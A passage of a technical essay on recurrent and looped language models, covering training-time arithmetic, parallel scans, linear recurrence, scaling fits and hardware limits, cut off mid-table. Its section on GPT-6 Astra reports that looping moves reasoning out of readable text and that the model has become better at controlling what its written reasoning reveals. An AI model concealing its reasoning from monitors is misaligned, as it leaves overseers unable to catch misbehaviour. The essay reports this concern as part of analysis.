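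Let $D$ be the number of tokens in the training data, $B$ the number in a batch, $L$ the length of each text and $\tau$ the time one forward step takes. With backward steps twice as long as forward ones,

$$\text{training time} = \frac{D}{B} \times L \times 3\tau$$

Training on 30 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million takes 7.5 million updates. If a forward step takes 1 millisecond, each update takes $8{,}192 \times 3$ milliseconds, or about 25 seconds, and the run takes 5.8 years. If batches of 64 million tokens worked equally well, the run would take 133 days.

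| Time per forward step | Batches of 4 million tokens | Batches of 64 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 5.8 years | 133 days |
| 0.5 milliseconds | 2.9 years | 67 days |
| 0.1 milliseconds | 213 days | 13 days |

The number of chips does not appear in the formula. A batch of 4 million tokens contains 488 texts of this length. If the model uses 37 billion weights per token, as DeepSeek V3 does, one forward step for all 488 texts takes about $3.6 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP. Fewer than 40 H100s running at full speed could do that in a millisecond, so nearly all of the 24,000 that Meta used for Llama 3 70B would be idle. More chips would help only if they shortened the step by splitting the arithmetic and the reading of weights. That works until the chips spend most of the step exchanging results.

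A transformer makes only one pass up and down its layers per update. If each pass took 3 milliseconds, the waiting would add up to about six hours over the whole run. The rest of the training time goes to arithmetic, which a company can spread over more chips.

Longer texts make the comparison worse for the recurrent model. A batch of 4 million tokens holds only 30 texts of 131,072 tokens each, and the 5.8 years become 93 years.

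The assumed 1 millisecond is reasonable for a model that feeds the output of its last layer back into its first. Such a model takes as long to process each input token as a transformer takes to generate one, and Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 imply 0.87 milliseconds per generated token.

Other recurrent designs can be much faster. In *M²RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion weights, of which 1.1 billion were active for any one token, on 100 billion tokens, in batches of 1,024 texts of 4,096 tokens each. At 3 milliseconds per token position, a run would have taken 81 hours. Their runs took 14 to 20 hours on 64 H100s, although that range also covers models with little or no step-by-step recurrence. The models were small, and each recurrent layer passed its state only to itself. Most of the work in such a layer doesn't involve the state, so the chips can do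 it for all tokens at once and only need to do the small state update one token at a time.

Even so, a model with this kind of recurrence in every layer trained roughly 2.7 times more slowly than a transformer on texts of 4,096 tokens, and 4.5 times more slowly on texts of 16,384. A company could tolerate that slowdown. The training times of years in the table are for a large model with a recurrent loop that runs through all its layers, spread over far more chips than its batch can keep busy.

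### Linear recurrence and the parallel scan

Some recurrences do not need to run in order. Suppose each token halves the state and then adds a number, and that the numbers for four tokens are 8, 4, 2 and 6. Starting from zero, the states are 8, 8, 6 and 9. A chip can find them in two rounds instead of four steps:

1. It merges the first two tokens into a single rule, "take a quarter of the state and add 8". At the same time, it merges the last two into "take a quarter of the state and add 7".
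2. The first merged rule, applied to zero, gives 8 as the second state. The chip applies the other merged rule to this and gets $2 + 7 = 9$, the fourth state. At the same time, it applies the third token's own rule and gets $4 + 2 = 6$, the third state.

In general, if $s_t = a_t s_{t-1} + b_t$, two steps combine into

$$s_t = (a_t a_{t-1})\, s_{t-2} + (a_t b_{t-1} + b_t)$$

which has the same form as one step. Each round doubles the number of tokens a rule covers, so 8,192 tokens need only 13 rounds. This method is called a parallel scan. Gonzalez traces it to a 1973 paper by Harold Stone, who had in mind the ILLIAC IV, an early parallel computer designed for 256 processors.

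The trick depends on the rule being linear, meaning that it only multiplies the state and adds to it. Classic recurrent networks also apply a nonlinear function, for example one that squashes the result into the range from −1 to 1. Two rounds of multiplying, adding and squashing don't simplify into one, so merging them doesn't reduce the work.

Designers have therefore built models with linear recurrence. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba are one family. Linear attention is another, and it starts from an ordinary transformer. Attention normally compares the current token with each earlier one and puts the result through an exponential function. Without the exponential, the model no longer has to keep the earlier tokens apart. It can add each token's key $k_t$ and value $v_t$ to a running total,

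$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

and look up what it needs in $S_t$, a grid of fixed size.

In *Linear Transformers Are Faster After All*, Buckman and Gelada (2024) compared ways of training such a model. Adding up the totals in parallel was about ten times as fast as doing so token by token, although it took more arithmetic. A still faster method cut the text into chunks, used attention within each chunk and passed a total only from one chunk to the next. With this method, the model trained faster than an optimised transformer at every model size and text length they tried. But it learned less well than the transformer, and the gap grew with longer texts.

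Later designs, which can also erase parts of the state, have largely closed that gap. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, the linear model Mamba-2 reached a perplexity of 13.7 on Wikipedia text, against 14.9 for a transformer of the same size (lower is better). Models with a fixed-size state still have trouble retrieving details. On questions about facts stated earlier in a text, Mamba-2 scored 41.8% and the transformer 45.5%. A hybrid with one attention layer for every seven Mamba-2 layers scored 55.1%, and several companies now use such hybrids.

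Replacing the KV cache with a fixed-size state also speeds up generation. Mishra and colleagues' recurrent model generated 539 tokens per second for a single text, compared with 372 for the transformer. For 32 texts at once, it generated a total of 4,847 tokens per second, compared with the transformer's 1,815. Cannell was therefore too pessimistic when he called recurrent networks as inefficient as transformers at generating text. A recurrent network still has to read its weights for every token, but it avoids reading a KV cache for each text, which batching cannot share across texts.

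### The parallelism tradeoff

Linear recurrence trains quickly, but it may do so by giving up what made recurrence attractive. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved an early version of the $\mathsf{TC}^0$ limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. They suggested that the limit comes from the parallelism that makes transformers easy to train, and that any equally parallel design would have similar limits. If so, companies can train only shallow models at massive scale.

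They called the idea speculative and said shallowness might even help by steering training towards simpler solutions, though they had no evidence for this.

State-space models were a good test, since they look recurrent but are as parallel as transformers. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that S4 and Mamba have the same limit as transformers. Suppose a model has to track the order of five cups. Swapping cups 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives a different result from making the same swaps in reverse order. But Mamba multiplies each number in its state by a separate factor, and such multiplications give the same product in any order. In the paper's experiments, a classic recurrent network learned a closely related task with a single layer, while transformers, S4 and Mamba could not learn it for long sequences with any fixed number of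 layers.

The same paper also gives a way to relax the limit. If the input determines how the update mixes the numbers in the state, one linear layer can learn the task and still train in parallel. Two newer linear models, DeltaNet and RWKV-7, use forms of this mixing that need little compute, and companies and researchers have trained both designs at large scale.

In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked out how much parallelism each type of model must give up. Their measure was the depth of the circuit needed to imitate the model, using gates with only a few inputs each. For texts of 64,000 to 1 million tokens, a transformer needs a depth proportional to 16 to 20, and the new linear models need at most about three times as much. Classic nonlinear networks probably need 256 to 400, even if their numbers have limited precision. But the nonlinear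 networks can solve problems that the linear ones cannot, such as determining whether a path connects two points in a network, and only they did well in experiments on that task.

So the tradeoff is gradual. A model can compute somewhat more than a transformer can in a single pass and lose almost no training speed. It is less certain that training will find the solutions that theory permits. Mishra and colleagues trained several models to track the order of three objects through 128 changes. One linear model that could solve the task in theory was nearly perfect up to 256 changes and then got worse, while two nonlinear networks were still at least 99.5% accurate at 512.

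### Solving a nonlinear recurrence all at once

Since 2023, researchers have also found ways to train nonlinear networks in parallel. The idea is to guess all 8,192 states at once and then correct the guesses together. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, describe the method as follows:

1. Start with a guess $h_t$ for the state at every token.
2. Apply the network's rule $f$ to each guess and measure by how much the result misses the next one, $r_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t) - h_t$. The chip can do this for all tokens at the same time.
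3. Near the current guesses, replace the curved rule with a straight-line approximation. The corrections $\delta_t$ then follow a linear recurrence, $\delta_t = J_t \delta_{t-1} + r_t$.
4. Solve that recurrence with a parallel scan, add the corrections to the guesses and repeat from step 2.

This is Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations, applied to the whole text. The backward pass needs only one scan because the rule for $g$ is already linear once the states are known.

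Danieli and colleagues at Apple needed only three repetitions for the networks they tested. For 8,192 tokens, that means about 39 rounds of scanning instead of 8,192 steps. Their software ran up to 665 times as fast as a simple step-by-step program. They used it to train two classic types of recurrent network, the GRU and the LSTM, with 7 billion weights each. Both had perplexities of about 9.2, compared with 9.55 for a similar transformer and 8.62 for Mamba-2.

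The speed required a simpler network. $J_t$ describes how every number in the state affects every other, so for a state of 4,096 numbers it has almost 17 million entries. Storing them at 16 bits for every token in an 8,192-token text would take 275 GB per layer. Danieli and colleagues avoided this by letting each number in the state depend only on its own previous value. The numbers can still mix in the layers above, but Mishra and colleagues object that the change makes the recurrence much less powerful. Gonzalez and coauthors instead kept the full network and simplified only the corrections, which saves memory but can require more repetitions.

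The method can also fail to save any time. Gonzalez proved that it always reaches the right answer in at most as many repetitions as there are tokens, but needing that many would be slower than taking the steps in order. If small errors shrink from one state to the next, the number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but if they grow, as in a chaotic system like the weather, the method needs too many repetitions to be useful. A network in which errors shrink can still have a memory, just as a light switch returns to its position after a slight nudge but stays on or off until someone flips it. Long-range calculations in which every small detail matters are harder to do with such a network.

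None of these results removes the problem for a model that loops through its whole stack of layers. ParaRNN's recurrence stays within a layer. In principle, the same equations apply to the larger loop, but the state would include everything the last layer passes back, and $J_t$ would describe its effect through a hundred layers of attention and other calculations. Nobody has shown that this works for a large language model.

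### Cheaper compromises

A designer can also keep the slow sequential steps but limit them to fewer layers. Mishra and colleagues replaced one layer of a 40-layer hybrid model with a nonlinear recurrent layer and ran it token by token. Training slowed by at most 6%. Perplexity fell from 13.5 to 13.1, nearly as low as when they replaced all the linear recurrent layers, and the average score on a set of long-text tasks rose from 23.1 to 30.4.

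Their work also suggests that slow training was not the only reason recurrent networks fell behind. The state in their older type of network held 1,360 numbers. Expanding the state to 86,016 numbers, with almost the same number of weights, lowered a small model's perplexity from 33.5 to 26.4, and adding a gate then lowered it to 23.0.

Truncated backpropagation shortens the backward pass. The network still reads the text in order, but the software cuts it into segments and sends no learning signal from one segment to the previous one. The backward passes for all segments can then run at the same time. With segments of 128 tokens, this would cut the 5.8-year run to about two years. But the model would get no direct signal about what it should have remembered from more than 128 tokens earlier.

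Another compromise is to train an ordinary transformer first and add recurrence near the end. Running only the last 1% of the 30 trillion tokens through the slow loop would take three weeks. The model would have to learn to use the loop from those 300 billion tokens, but that is three times as many as Mishra and colleagues used for an entire training run. Premise 4 is therefore a much stronger argument against using recurrence throughout the training of the largest models than against adding some recurrence.

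### Does recurrence have to be there from the start?

François Chaubard thinks such workarounds don't address the real problem. In *(Train Time) Recurrence as a necessary condition for General Intelligence*, he accepts that a language model can carry out any procedure when it can write any number of steps. But ordinary training uses a method called teacher forcing, in which the model always continues from the correct text, so it never practises this.

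As an example, Chaubard imagines that people know only bubble sort, which goes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. For 1,000 items, this takes up to about 500,000 comparisons. Merge sort, which splits the list, sorts each half in the same way and merges them, takes about 10,000. Chaubard argues that a model trained on worked examples of bubble sort would never come up with merge sort, however much it wrote. A model that could loop freely during training might find it, because nobody would prescribe its intermediate steps.

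Chaubard extends this to mathematics, arguing that training on more formal proofs will never teach a model a new way to prove theorems. He asks how anyone could train a model to solve a Millennium Prize problem when no worked solution exists. OpenAI's agents answered that question with their Navier–Stokes proof, which they found by writing text. Even if their model also looped internally, as GPT-6 Astra reportedly does, OpenAI's models are too shallow for this to be the unlimited looping that Chaubard calls necessary.

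Reinforcement learning could also lead a model to merge sort. If the model tried something like it during a rollout, and finishing quickly earned more reward, training would make the model more likely to do so again.

The model has to try a better sorting method before it can learn it, though, because it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all use bubble sort and score the same. Backpropagation through time doesn't need a lucky attempt, because it calculates how a small change to each internal step would have improved the answer. This is an advantage of recurrence during training, and the nonlinear networks that kept track of three objects far beyond their training length may be a small example of it. But small changes may not lead from one sorting method to a very different one either, and Chaubard offers no experiment in which they do.

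Both of his proposed remedies avoid full backpropagation through time, which also shows how demanding it is. One truncates it to a single step, as in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which loops internally. The other drops the backward pass, runs the model with slightly different weights and keeps whatever change improves the result. Each comparison gives only one number for adjusting billions of weights, so learning anything complicated takes a great many comparisons. The forward pass would still run one step at a time.

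## Recurrent language models built so far

If missing recurrence were the main obstacle to AGI, a language model with recurrence should be far better than an ordinary transformer trained with the same amount of computation. Researchers have now built enough recurrent models to test this. Most use looping, which avoids the long waits of recurrence over tokens because the number of sequential steps depends on the number of loops, not the length of the text.

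### How a looped model works

In a common design, a few opening layers turn the tokens into internal vectors, a middle block of layers runs several times on its own output, and a few closing layers predict the next token. In symbols,

$$s_0 = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(s_{i-1}, s_0), \qquad p = C(s_T)$$

where $x$ is the text, $P$, $R$ and $C$ are the opening, middle and closing layers, $T$ is the number of loops and $p$ is the prediction. Every loop receives $s_0$ again so that the model keeps hold of the original text.

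A looped model runs all the tokens through the first loop together, then through the second, and so on. If it runs 100 layers four times on a training text of 8,192 tokens, it takes 400 sequential layer-steps. A 100-layer model that passed its last layer's result from each token to the next would take 819,200. Looping therefore keeps training parallel across tokens and still lets early layers use what late layers computed on the previous loop.

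However, each extra loop requires as much arithmetic as the first and slows generation. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model that looped twice took 2.0 times as long to generate each token as the same model without loops, and one that looped four times took 3.9 times as long. Looping therefore eases the problem in premise 3 but worsens the one in premise 2, unless it saves the model from writing some of its reasoning.

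Two models from 2025 showed that looping works in language models of a useful size. Huginn has 3.5 billion weights and loops 32 times. Ouro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, has up to 2.6 billion weights, loops four times and trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Both often matched much larger ordinary transformers. But Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, object that comparing models by their number of weights is unfair when one model uses each weight many times. By their count, the larger Ouro should compete with an ordinary model of 10.4 billion weights, and Huginn with one of 112 billion. (The figure for Huginn is too high, since it loops only its middle layers.)

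### What a loop is worth

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) measured how a repeated layer compares with a new one. All the main models ran 20 layers per token. The ordinary model had 20 different layers. The looped models had two opening layers, two closing layers and a repeated block between them, which was either eight layers run twice, four run four times or two run eight times. They had fewer weights than the ordinary model but did nearly the same arithmetic per token.

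The researchers then fitted a formula to 116 training runs:

$$L = E + A\,(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

Here $L$ is the model's error in predicting new text, $N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of weights it uses once, $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number of weights inside the loop, $r$ is the number of loops and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The remaining letters are fitted constants. Running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks if $\varphi$ were 1, and the repeats would be useless if $\varphi$ were 0.

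Schwethelm and colleagues found $\varphi = 0.46$, with a 95% confidence range of 0.41 to 0.53. Running a block four times is therefore about as effective as having $4^{0.46} \approx 1.9$ separate blocks, but it takes as much compute as four. A four-loop model with 410 million weights predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but training it takes as much compute as training an ordinary model with a billion.

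The gap showed no sign of closing in a larger test. With $4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, about 20 times the largest budget in the fit, a four-loop model's perplexity was still about 6% higher than an ordinary model's. This run used about two million times less compute than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

Poor training accounts for some of the shortfall. Many looped models use truncated backpropagation, which sends the learning signal back through only the last few loops. When Schwethelm and colleagues did this, $\varphi$ fell to 0.38. Adding hyperconnections, which are parallel channels that carry information between loops, raised $\varphi$ to 0.65, which would make four loops worth about 2.5 blocks.

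Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, examined truncation in nearly 600 training runs, with models of 58 million to 919 million weights and up to 16 loops. Sending the learning signal back through a loop takes twice as much computation as running the loop forwards. Running four loops and training only the last therefore takes $4 + 2 = 6$ units of computation, the same as running two loops and training both ($2 + 4$). By their fitted formula, the middle block is worth 1.4 blocks with four loops and 1.9 with two. Truncation can help if the number of loops is fixed, but a company that can choose the number should usually run fewer loops and train them all.

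For fully trained loops, the formula for the block's worth is

$$g(T) = e^{1.11\,(1 - T^{-1.26})}$$

which can never exceed about 3.0, however many loops the model runs. Xiong and colleagues assumed that there was a ceiling, because earlier studies had found that the benefit of extra loops levels off, and used their data to estimate its height.

| Loops | Worth in blocks, from Schwethelm and colleagues' fit | Worth in blocks, from Xiong and colleagues' fit |
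|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 16 | not tested | 2.9 |

The estimates differ by 0.5 to 0.6 blocks for two and four loops, and by less for eight. The experiments differed slightly, since Schwethelm and colleagues shrank the middle block as they added loops and Xiong and colleagues kept it the same size. But in both fits, the benefit of adding a loop doesn't justify the extra compute.

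Xiong and colleagues therefore find that an ordinary transformer is the best choice at a fixed training budget, with two fully trained loops a close second. In a direct test, a two-loop model with 344 million weights predicted text very slightly better than an ordinary model with 471 million, but took 8% more compute to train. Its main benefit was needing 27% fewer weights.

### When memory is the limit

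Looping looks better when the number of weights is fixed, for example because the model has to fit on a small device. Extra training compute can then only go into more data or more loops. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) found in *Parcae* that data and loops should grow together, each in proportion to a fixed power of the compute. Xiong and colleagues agree, but would use most of the extra compute for data and add loops slowly.

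Prairie and colleagues also made looped models easier to train. They split each loop into a simple part, which multiplies the state by a matrix and adds the input, and a complicated part, which contains the usual transformer layers. If the simple part enlarges the state by half on every loop, 16 loops enlarge it more than 600 times. In their tests, the runs that failed were those that had learned to enlarge the state this way. Their design, Parcae, prevents the simple part from enlarging the state, and it trained reliably at settings where earlier designs failed.

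With 1.3 billion weights, Parcae scored up to 3 points higher on sets of standard tests than an ordinary transformer of the same size trained on the same data. It reached up to 87.5% of the quality of a transformer twice its size. Running more loops after training also helped, but the improvement soon levelled off, so looping for longer could not extend the model's reasoning much.

Gao and colleagues claim that looped models perform better than ordinary ones given the same resources, though they measure resources differently. They started from a design with 48 layers and about 30 billion weights, of which 3 billion are used for any one token. They halved the number of layers and ran each one twice. Because the software stored intermediate results for only half as many layers, each chip could process twice as many texts at once, which made training more efficient. They used the time saved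 to enlarge the model to 27 layers, each about an eighth wider than before. The resulting model, Loopie, has 20 billion weights.

Loopie does about 42% more arithmetic per token than the original design, but each training step takes about the same time. Gao and colleagues report that it performs substantially better. Their result doesn't contradict the scaling laws, which measure compute in FLOP, but time is a more useful measure for a company that pays for chips by the hour. Loopie's gains come partly from how GPUs use memory, so its success is only partly evidence for recurrence.

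Loopie's loops are also quite unlike the feedback in a brain. It runs layer 1 twice, then layer 2 twice, and so on, so nothing from its last layer returns to its first. Gao and colleagues compared this with repeating the whole stack, which does send late results back to early layers. Repeating the whole stack was slightly better at first, but repeating each layer overtook it after about 1.2 trillion training tokens. This is some evidence that lacking a path from late layers to early ones is not a severe handicap.

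### Knowledge and reasoning

Text prediction scores may understate how much looping helps reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues note that in earlier comparisons at equal compute, looped models were consistently worse than ordinary models at predicting text and recalling facts, but matched or beat them on reasoning tests.

This makes sense if a model stores facts in its weights. A looped model has fewer weights for the same compute, so it has less room for facts, but it takes as many steps per token and can apply the same rule repeatedly. Knowledge of names, places and phrases helps predict almost every word of ordinary text, while a long chain of inference helps only occasionally. Slightly worse average prediction could therefore hide a gain on difficult problems. Looping also gives up some capacity for knowledge in exchange for reasoning, and AGI would need both.

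### Passing a state from token to token

Recurrence over tokens lets the chain of steps grow with the text, unlike looping. Huang and colleagues, at Microsoft and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, studied one such model, the Latent Recurrent Transformer. It feeds the last layer's vector for each token into the layers that process the next token.

Huang and colleagues avoid training token by token by making one to four passes over the text, two on average. In each pass, the model processes all tokens at once and gives each token the final vector that the previous pass produced for the token before it. Like ParaRNN, the method starts from a rough guess at the states and improves it in parallel, but it stops after a few passes even if the states are still changing. When the model generates text, it uses the exact recurrence, because it has already finished processing the previous token.

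The table compares models trained on the same amount of text. Bits per byte is the average amount of information needed to correct a model's predictions for each byte of text, so lower is better.

| Model | Time per generated token | Bits per byte, 16-layer version | Bits per byte, 20-layer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1.0 | 0.818 | 0.788 |
| Ordinary transformer with twice as many layers | 2.0 | 0.798 | 0.767 |
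| Transformer that loops twice | 2.0 | 0.804 | 0.774 |
| Latent Recurrent Transformer | 1.1 | 0.798 | 0.762 |

Two training passes take about as much compute as one pass through twice as many layers, so the recurrent model and the deeper transformer needed roughly the same compute to train. The recurrent model predicted text at least as well with about half the weights, and it generated each token in just over half the time. This is some of the best evidence for premise 3, because it suggests that transformers lose something useful by not passing on their finished vectors. It also shows that recurrence can make generation faster.

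Huang and colleagues then gave the model a "thought token" after each ordinary token, an extra position where it can refine its internal vector without choosing a word. This is a form of latent reasoning. At the largest training budget they compared, this model reached 0.718 bits per byte, against 0.717 for the double-depth transformer and 0.729 for the two-loop one. The double-depth transformer had almost twice as many weights, and its lead over the thought-token model shrank from 0.014 at the smallest budget to 0.001 at the largest.

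PonderLM-2, another model with thought tokens, reached only 0.733. It doesn't feed its last thought directly into the next token. When Huang and colleagues removed this link from their own model, its performance moved towards PonderLM-2's, so some of the benefit came from the recurrence rather than the extra computation.

The reference models in these tests had only 0.8 billion and 1.3 billion weights, and the training method limits what the tests can show about recurrence. Training uses at most a few passes, so the learning signal can travel back along the recurrent link through only a few tokens. The model is therefore never directly trained to carry a changing state through thousands of tokens, an ability that Mozer and colleagues think requires step-by-step training. Better text prediction doesn't show that the model has learned to do this.

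### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

The most striking results for recurrence come from networks thousands of times smaller than a modern language model. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a looped network with 27 million weights and Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudoku puzzles. *Less is More* (2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, October 2026) presented InfiLoop, which also has 7 million weights and repeats a block of only two transformer layers.

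| Model | Weights | Sudoku-Extreme | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 55.0% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 74.7% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| InfiLoop | 7 million | 97.9% | 49.1% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0.0% | 15.8% | 1.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 could write out any number of steps but solved none of the Sudoku puzzles. In theory, writing out steps is enough to solve such problems, but the model had not learned to do it well. InfiLoop learned from 1,000 puzzles, each in 1,000 versions with the digits swapped or the grid rearranged, and then solved nearly all of the more than 400,000 new puzzles it was tested on.

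More loops do not automatically help. The Tiny Recursive Model replaces its whole state on every loop, so a bad loop can erase good work. In a test by Li and colleagues, its Sudoku score peaked at 62.2% after 468 layer-steps and fell to 58.1% after 1,872. It had first solved some puzzles and then spoiled the answers. InfiLoop instead moves only part of the way towards each new result:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \gamma_t\,(z_t - h_{t-1})$$

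Here $h_t$ is the state after loop $t$, $z_t$ is the new result that the layers compute, and $\gamma_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on $z_t$. If $\gamma_t$ is 0.1, the state moves a tenth of the way to $z_t$. InfiLoop learned to keep $\gamma_t$ small while it was still searching, raise it for the result that completed the puzzle, and then barely change the state. It reached 90.9% after 1,872 layer-steps and kept improving beyond 20,000 steps, which is about as many sequential steps as a brain takes in three minutes.

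Sudoku suits this method unusually well because the rules never change, the whole problem fits into 81 cells, and each deduction makes others possible. A short conventional program that tries digits and backtracks can also solve any Sudoku, so high scores on it are weak evidence of general intelligence. Each of these networks also has to be trained on its own type of puzzle. InfiLoop cannot read a question or apply what it learned from Sudoku to a legal contract.

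The ARC-AGI puzzles are a broader test, because each one has a different rule that the solver must infer from a few examples. Here the advantage of tiny networks has disappeared. The language models in the comparison date from early 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 55% on ARC-AGI-2 without writing any reasoning, four times InfiLoop's score. (Astra may use loops itself, but it can take only a small fraction of the steps InfiLoop takes.)

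*Towards One-Loop Inference for Looped Language Models* (2026) adds a reason to doubt that ARC-AGI-2 requires long loops. It describes a shortcut that predicts the result of most of the loops, so a solver needs only about two loops' worth of computation instead of 16. On ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles are more varied than Sudoku, a solver called CHARM scored 35.97% with all 16 loops and 35.14% with the shortcut. On Sudoku-Extreme, the shortcut lowered InfiLoop's score much more, from 92.29% to 71.53%.

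Even small looped networks can take a long time to train. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) estimated that a plain looped transformer would need about 97 days on eight gaming GPUs to learn the ARC-AGI puzzles, so it left that model out of the comparison. Most tiny solvers save time by sending the learning signal back through only some of their loops, such as seven of every 21 in InfiLoop.

### GPT-6 Astra

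The largest recurrent language model so far may be GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. The Information reported two days earlier that the model used looping. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development, according to Hashim (2026) in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* *OpenAI新模型“Astra”*, a Chinese summary of the report by 董, adds that the model sends a problem through its layers repeatedly before producing the next word, and that OpenAI was limiting the number of repeats to keep the written reasoning visible.

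OpenAI has confirmed much less. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, responded that the model's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but he did not deny that it uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for details, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post. The closest to a confirmation comes from Kahn, who reported that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping so that people could still follow the model's reasoning. Pachocki promised to share more about the design later.

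The launch documents don't settle the question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that, like the company's earlier ones, learned through reinforcement learning to reason in a written chain of thought. Its account of the training does not mention loops. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) does not discuss the architecture.

Anything more specific is guesswork, including the number of loops, the layers they cover and how much looping improved the model. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Pachocki's limit would allow Astra to run 100 layers twice or 50 layers four times. Two loops would fit the scaling law from Xiong and colleagues, but so would more layers with no loops.

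Astra's test results don't show why it improved either. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) calls the reports about its architecture rumours. It notes that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test of puzzle-solving and generalization, compared with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a combined index of programming tasks, Astra was among the best models but not far ahead. Looping might explain a larger gain on puzzles than on programming. But OpenAI also changed Astra's training data and methods, and Epoch AI estimates that Astra used more compute than any earlier model, so nobody outside the company can separate these effects.

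Safety researchers objected because looping moves some of a model's reasoning out of written text, which developers read to catch misbehaviour, and into internal vectors that people cannot read. Many were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors, who might copy the technique and take it much further.

OpenAI admits that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but doesn't blame the architecture. According to the system card, Astra is much better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause this. In a post quoted in *Astra* (Reece, 2026), Pachocki called monitoring written reasoning "fragile" and said it was getting worse for reasons that did not depend on architecture. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, similarly attributed the decline to more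 intelligent models.

OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but Raschka, who is outside the company, reached much the same conclusion. In the full article, which 机器之心 translated into Chinese, he argues that stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes to correct. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna needed 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody concluded that Sol was hiding its reasoning.

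### What the results mean for premises 3 and 5

Premise 3 correctly describes ordinary transformers, and the experiments with token-to-token recurrence suggest that lacking it is a real disadvantage. But the benefits of adding it, such as needing fewer weights or generating text faster, are about as large as those of other good design changes, and Premise 5 requires much larger ones. No recurrent language model has shown a general ability that an ordinary transformer with similar training compute lacks.

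A defender of premise 5 could reply that nobody has tested the idea fairly. The looped models run only a few loops, often with truncated training, and the Latent Recurrent Transformer learns through links that span only a few tokens. A large model trained with exact recurrence over long texts might have abilities that none of these models shows signs of. The experiments cannot rule this out, because such a model would take years to train on present hardware.

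Results from recurrent models so far make it less likely that current models lack general reasoning because they lack the brain's long chains of internal steps. If that were the reason, one would expect general reasoning to keep improving as models took more of those steps, but the benefit of extra loops in language models levels off quickly. The networks that do benefit from thousands of steps do so on Sudoku, which a conventional program can already solve.

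GPT-6 Astra is a problem for premise 5 whether or not the reports about it are true. If looping produced much of its improvement, OpenAI got that improvement on existing chips, so hardware did not prevent useful recurrence. If looping contributed little, the model's large advance on puzzles and reasoning came from other methods.

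## How long the hardware limits might last

Premise 6 is that growing computing power will soon remove both limits. Total computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. But most of that growth comes from making more chips, which mainly let a company run more copies of a model. Cannell argued in 2022 that a thousand times as many GPUs would run a thousand times as many copies of a brain-sized network, each no faster than before.

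The speed of a single copy depends on other quantities. When memory sets the pace, the time per token is roughly

$$t = d + \frac{W + BC}{\beta}$$

where $W$ is the size of the weights in bytes, $C$ is the size of one copy's KV cache, $B$ is the number of copies sharing the chips, and $\beta$ is the number of bytes per second that the chips can read together. The remaining term, $d$, is a fixed delay for starting each calculation and passing results between chips. Training a recurrent model token by token depends on much the same time, because it consists of billions of such steps in a row.

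### Growth in chips and in groups of chips

Epoch AI compared 47 chips that AI researchers commonly used between 2010 and 2023. The chips' arithmetic performance improved much faster than their memory, a pattern engineers call the memory wall.

| One chip, 2010–2023 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed (32-bit) | 2.3 years | 35% |
| Memory capacity | 4 years | 19% |
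| Memory bandwidth | 4.1 years | 18% |

Memory has improved faster since then. NVIDIA's H100, launched in 2022, reads 3.35 TB per second, and its 2026 Rubin chip reads 19.2 TB per second. Bandwidth therefore grew about 55% a year, compared with 42% for 16-bit arithmetic. Memory capacity has also grown, from 80 GB on the H100 to 432 GB on AMD's MI455X, according to *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* (Hart, 2026).

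Some of this growth comes from larger packages. Stratechery explains that the machines that print chips cannot expose an area larger than about 26 by 33 millimetres, so NVIDIA joined two chips to make the B200, which it counts as one GPU.

Linking chips has helped a single copy even more. The chips in a group can each hold part of the model and read their parts at the same time. NVIDIA connected H100s at full speed in groups of eight, and it now connects 72 chips in a rack. The table shows how long each group would take to read the 500 GB of weights in Kimi K2.6 at top speed.

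| Group | Combined bandwidth | Time to read 500 GB |
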